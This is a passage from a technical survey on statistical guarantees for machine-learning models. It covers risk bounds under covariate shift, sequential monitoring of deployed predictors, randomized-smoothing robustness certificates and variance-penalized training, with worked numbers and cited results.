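In the subgroup example, clipping at 5 gives a bias of at most 16 × 0.0005, or 0.008. With 1,000 examples, clipping reduces the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound from 0.18 to 0.043, so the certificate improves greatly even after adding the bias. With 100,000 examples, the last term is only 0.0018 without clipping, so clipping makes the certificate worse. The user can choose B′ from the distribution of v, but must do so without looking at the losses.

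Wang and Goel (2026) clip ratios that may be unbounded and must be learned. According to Pournaderi, they fit the clipped ratio directly, use unlabelled source data to estimate the bias as one minus the average clipped ratio, and raise the coverage target to compensate. Their guarantee holds for all thresholds at once, so it needs more calibration data than the argument with a single fixed threshold.

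The table gives results from Pournaderi's simulations of the subgroup example, with α and δ at 5%. Each entry shows how much wider the prediction interval is than the one from the weighted method without a safety margin.

| Method | 2,000 points | 5,000 points | 20,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pournaderi, weighted scores | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Pournaderi, clipped | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| Rejection sampling | 37% | 18% | 8% |
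| Rejection sampling, clipped | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Learn-then-test, Hoeffding–Bentkus test | 57% | 27% | 11% |
| Learn-then-test, empirical Bernstein test | infinite | 44% | 9% |
| Unweighted source data at a stricter level | 12% | 9% | 7% |

The method in the last row uses no weights. The source and target distributions differ by about 1% in total variation, so a prediction set with 4% miscoverage on the source has at most 5% on the target. With up to 5,000 points, this method does as well as any other in the table. It stops working when the total variation distance exceeds α.

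The ranking changes if large ratios are common in the target. In a smoother shift with B = 4, rejection sampling was the narrowest method because the exact binomial limit is tighter than Bernstein's inequality. The weighted method is better in large samples when the average ratio in the top 5% of the target is below about 0.45B, according to Pournaderi's approximation for small α and δ = 0.05.

### Estimating the shift

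The results in the table assume that the user knows Λ and the chi-squared divergence exactly. The user cannot compute these from the function v alone, because they also depend on how common each value of v is. Pournaderi estimates them from unlabelled source data, using half of the data to choose the clipping level and other settings, and the other half to compute upper limits with Maurer and Pontil's bound. This uses a fifth of δ.

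When large ratios are rare, these limits are tight only with many unlabelled points. The estimate of Λ uses squared ratios, which reach about 440. With 10,000 unlabelled points, the second half contains 2.5 members of the subgroup on average, and the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is about 1.3, while Λ is 0.26. With a million points, the last term is 0.013. For 5,000 calibration points, the extra width of the interval was 29% with 10,000 unlabelled points, 18% with 100,000 and 12% with a million, compared with 10% when the quantities are known. For the smoother shift with B = 4, 10,000 unlabelled points brought the width within half a percentage point of the width with known quantities. Rejection sampling does not need these limits, since it requires only B.

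A more basic problem is that v itself may be wrong. Let v̂ be the estimated ratio, scaled to average 1 under P. For a loss in [0,1], the weighted average then estimates a risk that differs from R_Q by at most

½ E_P[ |v − v̂| ]

More labelled source data will not reduce or reveal the error from using a wrong density ratio, because the source distribution is the same whichever ratio is correct. Suppose a classifier misses 40% of ill patients and is wrong about 2% of healthy ones. If the user assumes that 5% of target patients are ill, the weighted estimate of the error rate tends to 3.9% as the source sample grows. If 10% are actually ill, the true error rate is 5.8%.

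The error is often much smaller than this limit, since only errors in v that are related to the loss matter. In one of Pournaderi's simulations, a logistic regression that distinguished source from target inputs gave a limit of 0.02 to 0.06, depending on sample size, but changed miscoverage by only 0.002 to 0.005. A kernel density estimate in five dimensions also changed miscoverage by only 0.003, but its largest ratio was 36 instead of 4. This led to a safety margin of 0.20, twice the allowed miscoverage, which made the estimate useless for a certificate.

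Park and colleagues replace the single estimate with a range of possible ratios for each example. They assume the worst case, using the highest ratio for each calibration point that the set fails to cover and the lowest for each one that it covers. They tested this on DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, and allowed 10% miscoverage. A method that ignored the shift missed the correct label 14.2% of the time when the target was sketches and 36.3% when it was infographics. With ranges of ratios, the miscoverage was 7.8% in both cases, but this required large sets, averaging 40 labels for sketches and 216 for infographics.

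Single estimates of the ratio were less reliable. One version exceeded the 10% limit on three of the six styles, and another returned all 1,000 labels on shifted versions of ImageNet. The guarantee for the ranges also assumes that the two distributions are smooth to a known degree, and Park and colleagues leave rigorous ways to estimate that smoothness to future work. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) instead corrects the rejection sampling method for errors in the estimated ratio, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

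### Refusing to certify

A predictor can lower its error rate by declining to answer hard questions, so a certificate that covers only the answers it gives may be of little use if it rarely answers. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires, under covariate shift, both that the predictor answer at least a share β of the target questions and that at most a share α of its answers be wrong. The procedure either certifies one confidence threshold from a fixed list or refuses to certify any.

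With n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target questions, certification is possible when β is below the highest achievable share by an amount of order

√(β/n)/κ + √(β/m)

where κ depends on how coverage and risk trade off near that limit. The labelled examples are needed to bound the error rate, and the unlabelled questions to check how many the predictor would answer. In simulations, halving the distance to the limit took about four times as many labelled examples.

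This formula does not account for uncertainty about v. Liu and colleagues prove that if the user knows only an upper limit on v, no amount of data is enough in general. Their practical version assumes that the ratio is constant within each of several groups of inputs that the user specifies in advance. In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, the version with known ratios issued 583 certificates, and the practical version, which has to estimate the shift, issued 8. None of them was false.

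The audit also supports the earlier point about effective sample size. In one family of simulations, the number of examples required had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the usual effective sample size, but 0.94 with a measure based only on the weights of the answered questions.

Liu and colleagues also tried to certify a system that moved from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, which is about news stories, but the procedure did not certify it. A later check suggested that the system could not answer the required share of questions at the permitted error rate, so more data would not have helped.

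### Choosing where to sample

In a simulator, the user can choose the source distribution, and a good choice reduces the variance. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) applies this to controllers. It starts with a set of states, such as speeds and distances between two cars, from which a controller is supposed to be safe. The target Q is the distribution of starting states in normal use, and the loss is 1 if a simulated run fails.

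Failures are rare under Q, so Dietrich and colleagues first search for the region where they occur. They then draw a share a of the starting states from this region and the rest from Q. The density of the mixture is at least (1 − a) times that of Q, so no weight exceeds 1/(1 − a). With a = 1/2, for instance, B is 2. The certificate is the weighted empirical Bernstein bound above. (Their theorem as printed has the last term inside the square root, but the proof correctly puts it outside.)

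One test of the method used a simulated car that has to brake behind another. The candidate safe set assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3 metres per second squared, and 0.845% of starting states led to a collision. The certificate approached this percentage at a rate close to 1/n, while the exact binomial limit from ordinary sampling approached it at about 1/√n.

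The faster rate cannot last indefinitely. Even if the search finds the failure region perfectly, half of the samples at a = 1/2 still come from Q and rarely fail, so the weighted loss keeps some variance. Its standard deviation would be about 0.0084, compared with 0.092 for ordinary sampling. At δ = 0.05, the bound's 1/n term then exceeds the variance term until n is above half a million.

A second test used a quadrotor with 12 state variables. With a million samples and δ set to one in a million, the certificate was 1.38%, compared with a binomial limit of 1.43% and a true failure rate of about 1.37%. The search had missed some of the failures, so Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the samples from the region it found. A poor search loosens the certificate but leaves it valid, because the weights are known exactly.

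### Monitoring when labels arrive over time

Sometimes the correct labels become available after the predictor is in use, for example when a patient's diagnosis is confirmed. The user can then measure the target risk directly, without a likelihood ratio or an assumption about the type of shift. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use such labels to decide when to raise an alarm. Because many shifts do little harm, they test whether the risk has risen by more than a tolerance, rather than whether the distribution has changed.

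Before deployment, the user computes an upper limit U on the source risk from held-out data, with failure probability δ/2. After each new label, a confidence sequence with the same failure probability gives a lower limit L_t on the target risk. The alarm goes off when

L_t > U + tolerance

If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if one of the two limits is wrong. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most δ, however long the monitoring lasts.

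Repeating a fixed-sample test would not guarantee that the chance of ever failing stays within δ. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a normal-theory limit with δ = 10% failed about 10% of the time at any one sample size, but the chance that it had failed at least once soon rose above 10%. Splitting δ among the tests restores the guarantee, but in the simulations this gave looser limits than a confidence sequence.

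Bounds that use the variance allow earlier alarms. Suppose a classifier makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 source examples, δ is 0.05 and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The alarm goes off when L_t reaches 11.3% with Hoeffding's bound, but at only 8.1% with the exact binomial limit. In simulations with a changing mix of two classes, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds adapted to the variance detected harmful shifts more often and with fewer target examples than Hoeffding's bound did.

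They also tested the alarm on image classifiers. In one test, they trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, moved or crossed by a zigzag line, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although moved digits are arguably the easiest of the three for a person to read. Another test used prediction sets for small colour photographs, with a tolerance of 5 points. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

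If the target distribution keeps drifting, the alarm applies to the running risk, the average of the expected losses so far. The betting intervals require a constant mean, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence from Howard and colleagues instead. But the running risk changes slowly. If the classifier above has an error rate of 2% on its first 10,000 target examples and 20% after that, the running risk stays below 8.1% for another 5,000 examples.

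One remedy is to start a new test at every example and raise the alarm when any test does. The guarantee then becomes that, if nothing is wrong, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ examples. At δ = 0.05 this minimum is only 20 examples, so the user has to choose a much smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detection method, whose delay shrinks as the rise in risk grows.

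A monitor may raise no alarm simply because it has too few labels to show that the risk has risen, so the absence of an alarm does not certify that the risk is acceptable. A user who wants assurance needs the upper limit of the confidence sequence, which bounds the risk so far but not the risk on future data. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), which uses betting arguments to monitor a changing risk, states the same limitation about future data and suggests that limits on the size or speed of the shift could give stronger assurances.

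### Monitoring with few or no labels

Labels from deployed systems are often expensive or late, so *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces them with estimates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that the false-alarm guarantee of such methods depends on assumptions about how well calibrated a model's probabilities are. These assumptions are hard to check and may well fail under a shift. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends monitoring to models that keep adapting to new data after deployment.

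Zhang and colleagues combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model, such as a language model. For each batch of data, their estimate of the risk is

η × (average synthetic loss on unlabelled data) + (average true loss) − η × (average synthetic loss on labelled data)

where the synthetic loss compares the predictor's output with the synthetic label. The two terms with η have the same expected value, so they cancel on average however bad the synthetic labels are. The false-alarm guarantee therefore needs no assumption about them. The user may also adjust η over time, as long as each value depends only on earlier batches.

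Accurate synthetic labels reduce the variance. Suppose the predictor is wrong on 20% of examples, the synthetic labels are wrong on 5%, and each batch has 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. The average of the true losses alone has a variance of 0.008. With η = 1, the combined estimate has a variance of at most 0.0027. Achieving that with the true losses alone would take about three times as many labels.

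But the combined estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η, so its range is three times as wide at η = 1 as at η = 0. The confidence sequence, again of the empirical Bernstein type, has to allow for this range, so synthetic labels can delay an alarm when there have been only a few batches. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, on a language model graded by another language model, and on a telecommunications task. The method tracked the risk more accurately and raised alarms sooner than the methods that used only true labels or only synthetic ones.

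## Robustness of single predictions under random input noise

The certificates so far bound a predictor's average loss over many inputs. Sometimes the user instead wants to know whether a small change to a single input, such as a photograph, could change its label, perhaps when an attacker chooses the change. Randomized smoothing addresses this question for a modified classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the input hardly alters the distribution of the noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote by much.

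### The certified radius

Let ω be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the input. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the same probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier returns the same label after any change to the input shorter than

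R = (ω/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function. R is the certified radius. Length here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 can turn one black pixel white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels.

The proof treats the change in input as a shift between two known distributions, the noise around the old input and the noise around the new one. Their likelihood ratio depends only on how far a noisy copy lies in the direction of the change. The least robust classifier with a given p_A therefore returns label A on one side of a plane perpendicular to that direction and another label on the other. After a change of length d, it still returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/ω). The same argument shows that the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/ω), and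 the two bounds are equal at d = R.

With two classes and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 1.28ω. The Kullback–Leibler and Hellinger certificates for whole distributions would give only 1.01ω and 0.94ω, because they cover every shift of a given size. Knowing only p_A and p_B, one cannot certify a larger radius, but a particular classifier can be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed label never changes, even though its certified radius can be made arbitrarily small.

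### Hard votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the user must estimate it from noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues guess the top label from 100 copies, then draw 100,000 fresh ones and count how many get that label. Each result is 0 or 1, so the exact binomial limit applies and the sample variance adds no information beyond the count. They replace p_A with its lower confidence limit p and p_B with 1 − p, which simplifies the radius to ωΦ⁻¹(p). If p is not above 1/2, the procedure abstains.

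Even when the votes are unanimous, the number of copies limits the radius. At δ = 0.001, the radius is 2.46ω for 1,000 copies, 3.20ω for 10,000 and 3.81ω for 100,000. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tightens the binomial limit slightly by randomizing it. It also uses a confidence sequence instead of fixing the number of copies in advance, so sampling can stop early on easy inputs.

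Replacing p_B with 1 − p wastes information when the other votes are spread over many labels. If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.20, the simplified formula certifies nothing, while the full one gives 0.36ω. But the full formula needs an upper limit on p_B, and the user identifies the runner-up label from the same votes used to compute that limit. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, show by a counterexample that giving the two labels δ/2 each is not enough. Dividing δ by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet, is safe. To divide δ fewer ways, they use a small first sample to merge unlikely labels into one group, which usually leaves three to five groups.

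### Soft scores

A classifier usually produces a probability for each label, and smoothing can average these scores instead of counting votes. *MACER* (2020) proves that the radius formula still holds with the average scores in place of p_A and p_B. The proof uses the fact that for any function with values in [0,1], Φ⁻¹ of its noisy average changes by at most 1/ω per unit of distance. The scores can have a small variance, so an empirical Bernstein limit can be tighter than Hoeffding's.

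Suppose a classifier gives the top label a score of 0.7 on half of the noisy copies and 0.9 on the other half. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.1. For ω = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the simplified formula gives these radii:

| Noisy copies | Hoeffding radius | Empirical Bernstein radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.145 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 | 0.324 | 0.369 |
| 10,000 | 0.389 | 0.411 |
| 100,000 | 0.410 | 0.418 |
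| No limit | 0.421 | 0.421 |

With 1,000 noisy copies of the input, Hoeffding's lower limit on the average score is 0.741 and the empirical Bernstein limit is 0.770. The higher limit makes the certified radius 14% larger. Hoeffding's bound is better below about 150 copies. A betting interval would raise the radius for 1,000 copies to about 0.39, which Hoeffding's bound reaches only with 10,000 copies.

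The difference matters more for confident predictions, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Lowering the limit from 0.80 to 0.79 reduces the radius by 0.035ω, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces it by 0.27ω. If the scores average 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.02, 10,000 copies give a radius of 0.95 with Hoeffding's bound and 1.12 with the empirical Bernstein bound.

However, hard votes would do much better in the example with 1,000 copies. Every copy gives the top label more than half the probability, so all 1,000 votes agree and the radius is 1.23. Averaging the scores lowered the sampling error but also lowered the quantity being estimated, from 1 to 0.8. *MACER* reports the same pattern for nine CIFAR-10 models, where hard votes with the exact binomial limit consistently gave larger radii than soft scores with the empirical Bernstein limit. A gap remained even when the scores were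 sharpened until they were practically votes. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the empirical Bernstein limit gives a radius of 3.57ω, while the exact binomial limit gives 3.81ω.

Soft scores give a larger radius than vote counts when the votes are split. Suppose the top label wins on 60% of copies with a score of 0.9 and narrowly loses on the rest with a score of 0.45. Its share of the vote is 0.6, but its average score is 0.72, so using scores instead of votes raises the radius from 0.25ω to 0.58ω, ignoring sampling error.

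The radius formula also makes little use of a small variance. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance of the scores to estimate their average, but the formula must then hold for every function with that average, including one that jumps between 0 and 1. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar et al. (2020) use the whole distribution of the scores to certify that the classifier's confidence stays above a threshold. This gave significantly larger radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than using the average alone.

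A simple version of this idea works for the invented scores. Suppose the user picks a cutoff of 0.7 before drawing the 1,000 copies. None of them scores below 0.7, so by the exact binomial limit, at most 0.69% of all noisy copies do. Moving the input can raise the share of low scores, but it stays below 2/7 for any change shorter than 0.95. The average score therefore stays above 0.7 × 5/7 = 1/2. The same sample now gives a radius of 0.95 instead of 0.37.

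### Lipschitz constants and the variance of the scores

The variance of the scores under noise depends on how quickly they change with the input. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality makes this precise. For a score h with Lipschitz constant L,

Var[ h(x + noise) ] ≤ ω² × E[ ‖∇h‖² ] ≤ ω²L²

Here ∇h is the gradient of the score, and the middle term contains its average squared length over the noisy copies. If ω is 0.25 and L is 0.4, the standard deviation is at most 0.1. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) use this inequality to argue that smoother classifiers need fewer noisy copies, and that the empirical Bernstein bound should be used to benefit from this.

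For real networks, the inequality explains the direction of the effect but gives no useful number. Delattre and colleagues (2025) estimated local Lipschitz constants for a 110-layer network. The estimate was 235 after ordinary training, 27 after training with noise of 0.12, and 3.8 after training with noise of 1.0. Multiplying the last two by their noise levels gives limits of 3.2 and 3.8 on the standard deviation, but the standard deviation of a score in [0,1] can never exceed 1/2. The estimates are also not guaranteed upper limits, and the guaranteed limit, the product of the layers' constants, was always above nine billion. The sample variance avoids the problem because it measures the spread directly.

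Designing a network to have a small Lipschitz constant can also enlarge the certified radius directly. The 2023 paper proves that the average score then changes up to 21% more slowly than either smoothing or the constant alone would guarantee. For a small CIFAR-10 network with a constant of at most 5, 27% of test images were certified at radius 0.25 using the constant alone, 28% using smoothing alone and 39% using both.

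### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At radius 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reached 43% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet in 2019. *MACER*, which trains the network to have large certified radii, raised these figures to 59% and 57%.

In 2023, Delattre and colleagues built on a system by Carlini and colleagues that removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. For each image, they used a small sample of noisy copies to choose among three ways of turning the network's outputs into scores, each at 50 levels of sharpness. They then used fresh noisy copies and the empirical Bernstein bound to certify the prediction made with that choice. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at δ = 0.001, using the best of three noise levels for each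 radius.

| Data set | Copies per image | Radius | Hard votes, binomial limit | Chosen scores, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 0.25 | 74.41 | 76.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 58.25 | 60.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 1.0 | 29.91 | 32.35 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.5 | 69.57 | 69.84 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 1.0 | 51.55 | 53.85 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 2.0 | 25.53 | 27.43 |

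The gain was largest at high noise, where votes are often split. At a noise level of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 33% to 43%. But nearly all the progress on ImageNet since 2019 came from better networks, as the column for hard votes shows.

These gains also come with a weaker guarantee. The method chooses the scores separately for each image, and the certificate covers only the classifier chosen for the original image. If an attacker alters the image first, the method may choose different scores and return a different label. The printed algorithm also uses the full δ for each class's margin, although the limits must hold for all classes at once. Dividing δ among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would multiply the first term of the margin by 1.4 and the last by 1.9.

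Some recent figures are much higher but measure the size of a change differently. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 81% at radius 3.0, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. Altering 100 pixel values by 0.1 each has size 10 on this measure but a Euclidean length of 1, so the same radius covers far fewer changes. The method also replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, so its accuracy depends on that approximation.

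Sample size still limits certificates in applications. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 noisy copies per input and found certified accuracy up to 30 percentage points below the robustness measured under attack. The paper attributes the gap to the binomial limit. This is plausible because a radius of 0.15 at its noise level of 0.25 requires p_A to be at least 73%, and at δ = 0.001 about 82% of the 200 votes must agree to prove this. But part of the gap may come from how robustness was measured. The attacks were designed against a different model, which makes them weaker, and the measurement excluded inputs that the classifier got wrong without any attack.

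### What a certificate covers and how failures add up

Each certificate applies to one input, one way of measuring changes and one noise level. It guarantees that the label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. Higher noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. The ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues certified at radius 3 had an ordinary accuracy of 44%, compared with 67% for the one they used at radius 0.5. The certificate also describes the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, so an attacker who stays within the radius can still bring the vote close enough to a tie that a system with a limited number of copies abstains. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

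The failure probability δ also applies to each input separately. With δ = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, up to ten certificates can be false on average, and the chance that at least one is false can be almost 100%. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this, although they leave it out of their reported accuracies because it is negligible when δ is small. Let A be the share of m test images that the procedure labels correctly and certifies at radius r. If the noise is independent across images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

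[ A − δ − √( 2δ(1 − δ) ln(1/ρ) / m ) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ] / (1 − δ)

The user can compute this oracle Bernstein bound without estimating the variance, because a false certificate has probability at most δ and its indicator therefore has variance at most δ(1 − δ). With δ = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, the bound corrects a figure of 49% on 500 images to 48.4%. Hoeffding's bound in the same argument would give 43.5%.

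A user who needs every certificate to hold at once can divide δ by the number of images, which reduces the certified radius only slightly. For 10,000 images and an overall failure probability of 0.05, the largest radius certifiable from 100,000 copies falls from 3.81ω to 3.67ω.

Neither correction covers new images, because the 500 test images are only a sample. Accounting for this with the exact binomial limit lowers the 49% to about 45% at 95% confidence. The choice of test images therefore adds more uncertainty here than the random noise does.

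## Training for low loss variance

Up to this point, the variance has served to certify models and has played no part in training them. In the empirical Bernstein bound for M candidates, only the average loss and the sample variance differ from one candidate to another. Maurer and Pontil therefore propose choosing the model f that minimises

R_n(f) + λ√( V_n(f) / n )

In sample variance penalization, the user sets the weight λ on the variance penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, which minimizes only the average loss.

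Let f̂ be the chosen model and f* any model fixed in advance, such as the one with the lowest risk. Let σ* be the standard deviation of the loss of f*, and let L be ln(30N/δ), where N is the growth function from the uniform bounds. Maurer and Pontil prove that if λ = √(18L), then with probability at least 1 − δ

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ σ*√( 32L / n ) + 22L/(n − 1)

The proof bounds the risk of f̂ by its certificate, which is no higher than the certificate of f* because f̂ minimises the certificate. The certificate of f* is unlikely to be far above the risk of f*, since f* is a single fixed model whose average loss and sample variance are both close to their true values. The √32 is the sum of √18 from the certificate and √2 from the sampling error in the average loss of f*.

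For M candidates, the same argument gives constants of √8 and 14/3, with L = ln(6M/δ). With a million candidates, 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and σ* = 0.1, the chosen model's risk is at most 0.021 above the best candidate's. Hoeffding's bound guarantees only 0.043 for ordinary training. If the best candidate's loss is constant, the first term is zero and the guarantee improves to 0.0087.

### When the penalty helps and when it hurts

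Maurer and Pontil illustrate the difference with two candidates. The first always has a loss of 1/2. The second has a loss of either 0 or 1, with a mean of 1/2 + ε, so it is slightly worse. Ordinary training picks the second whenever its sample average is below 1/2. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.026, this happens about 5% of the time. With 100,000 examples, it happens just as often when ε = 0.0026, so a hundred times as much data reduces the possible error only tenfold.

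With 1,000 examples and λ = 2.5, the penalised rule picks the coin only if its average is below 1/2 by at least about 0.04. When ε = 0.026, the probability of that is less than one in 50,000. The theorem guarantees an excess risk of order 1/n here, but only if λ is large enough for the chosen δ. If λ stays at 2.5 as n grows, a small chance remains of picking a coin with ε of order 1/√n.

The penalty does harm if the better model has the more variable loss. If the coin's mean is instead 1/2 − ε and the other numbers stay the same, ordinary training correctly picks the coin 95% of the time, while the penalised rule picks it only about 20% of the time. Maurer and Pontil call this kind of situation "somewhat unnatural", arguing that when noise comes from many independent sources, the best model's loss should stay close to its mean. But a classifier that gives both labels a probability of 1/2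 on every input has a constant absolute error of 1/2, while one that has learned a weak but real pattern has a variable error, so the penalty favours the classifier that has learned nothing.

For the zero-one loss, the variance penalty doesn't change which model is chosen among those with error rates below 50%. The sample variance depends only on the error rate and rises with it, so the model with the fewest mistakes also has the smallest penalty. The penalty can change the choice only when losses are graded, as they are in most training, or when examples have different weights.

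Maurer and Pontil also ran a simulation with 500 candidates. Each candidate's loss was *a* ± *b* with equal probability, where *a* was drawn at random between 1/4 and 3/4 and *b* between 0 and 1/4. They used λ = 2.5 and samples of 10 to 500 examples, and averaged the results over 10,000 random sets of candidates. The penalised rule consistently found better candidates, but they note that the gain was small compared with the best candidate's risk of about 1/4. Ordinary training could not do much worse, because with 500 risks spread over an interval of length 1/2, many candidates are nearly as good as the best.

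### Fast rates without a penalty

Ordinary training can also have an excess risk of order 1/n. Take a model whose risk is Δ above the best model's, and consider its excess loss, which is the difference between the two models' losses on the same example. The excess loss has mean Δ, and ordinary training can prefer the worse model only if the sample average of the excess loss is zero or less. Suppose its variance is at most BΔ for some constant B. With L = ln(M/δ) for M candidates, Bernstein's inequality without its last term then rules out any model with Δ above √(2BΔL/n). Solving for Δ gives

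Δ ≤ 2BL/n

Bartlett and colleagues describe this link between the variance and the mean of the excess loss as the key to fast rates. It holds for squared error if predictions are bounded and the average of any two available models is also available. It also holds with B = 1 if some model has zero loss, because the variance of a loss in [0,1] never exceeds its mean.

In classification, the link depends on label noise. Suppose one of two labels has a probability of at least 80% for every input, and the best model always predicts that label. Wherever another model disagrees with the best one, its error rate is at least 60 percentage points higher, so it can disagree on at most a fraction Δ/0.6 of inputs. The excess loss is zero on all other inputs, so its variance is at most Δ/0.6, and B is about 1.7.

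The best model in this example can have an error rate of 20% and a standard deviation of 0.4. Maurer and Pontil's theorem then gives only a 1/√n rate for the penalised rule, although ordinary training already achieves 1/n. In the example of the constant loss and the coin, the penalised rule achieves 1/n and ordinary training only 1/√n. The excess loss there has a variance of about 1/4 however small ε is, so no constant B satisfies the Bernstein condition for every ε. The two examples differ because the penalty depends on the variance of a single model's loss, while the fast rates of ordinary training depend on the variance of the difference between two models' losses.

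### A convex version of the penalty

Many standard models are easy to train because the loss is a convex function of their parameters, which makes any local minimum a global one. The standard deviation of the loss is generally not convex, so adding it to the training objective can create local minima where training gets stuck.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show by example that the standard deviation of a model's loss can be non-convex in its parameter. Their model predicts a single number θ when the true value is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of the absolute error is 0.75 at θ = 0, falls to 0.71 at θ = 0.25 and rises to 1.41 at θ = 2. It then stays at 1.41 for all larger θ, and a convex function cannot level off after rising.

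Their solution is to minimise a worst-case average over reweighted versions of the sample. Give example i a weight v_i, where the weights are non-negative and average 1, and let χ² be the average of (v_i − 1)². The chi-squared bound for shifted distributions applies to these weights too, so the weighted average is at most R_n + √χ² × s, where s² is the sample variance with divisor n. It reaches this limit when

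v_i = 1 + √χ² × (ℓ_i − R_n)/s

These weights are allowed only if none is negative, which requires √χ² times the gap between R_n and the smallest loss to be at most s. If so, the worst case over all weights within the radius is exactly R_n + √χ² × s. Setting χ² to λ²/n makes the second term Maurer and Pontil's penalty, except that the variance has a different divisor.

For losses in [0,1], the worst case equals the penalised average if the sample variance is at least λ²/n. With λ = 2.5 and 1,000 examples, this means a standard deviation of at least 0.079. Duchi and Namkoong show that if the variance is smaller, the worst case is at most λ²/n below the penalised average.

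If the loss is convex, the worst-case average is also convex, because it is the maximum of weighted averages that are each convex. Training alternates between finding the weights that maximize the current model's average loss and adjusting the model to reduce the loss under those weights. Examples with high losses therefore have more influence than in ordinary training.

Duchi and Namkoong also prove a guarantee for the resulting model. For losses in [0,1], let t = ln((6N + 2)/δ) and choose a χ² of at least 18t/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, up to a rounding term of about 2/n, every model's risk is at most its worst-case average plus 11χ²/6. The model f̂ that minimises the worst case satisfies

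R(f̂) ≤ min over f of [ R(f) + 2√χ² × σ_f ] + 19χ²/6

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the loss of f. As in Maurer and Pontil's theorem, the excess risk is of order 1/n, up to logarithms, if the best model's loss hardly varies. The constants are larger, however. In the earlier example of a blood-test threshold, with N = 20,001, n = 10,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin above the average loss is 0.065, compared with 0.039 from Maurer and Pontil's uniform bound.

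In one of Duchi and Namkoong's examples, which they admit is contrived, the best model's loss never varies. They prove that for any sample size n of at least 20, ordinary training has an excess risk of at least 1/√n with probability at least 8.8%. Robust training has an excess risk of at most 45 ln n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. But 45 ln n/n is smaller than 1/√n only when n is above about 330,000, so comparing these rates is of little use at ordinary sample sizes.

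Duchi and Namkoong prove that robust training still achieves similarly fast rates for convex losses if the risk rises steeply enough around its minimum and the radius is not too large. In large samples, robust training shifts the parameters towards models with less variable losses, by an amount of the same order as the random error. This shift is zero for linear regression with normal noise and a correctly specified model.

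### Results on proteins and news articles

Duchi and Namkoong tested robust training on the task of predicting whether an HIV enzyme will cut a short protein sequence in the middle. The dataset has 6,590 sequences, and the enzyme cuts only 21% of them. Duchi and Namkoong trained on the logistic loss, a convex substitute for the zero-one loss, and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data.

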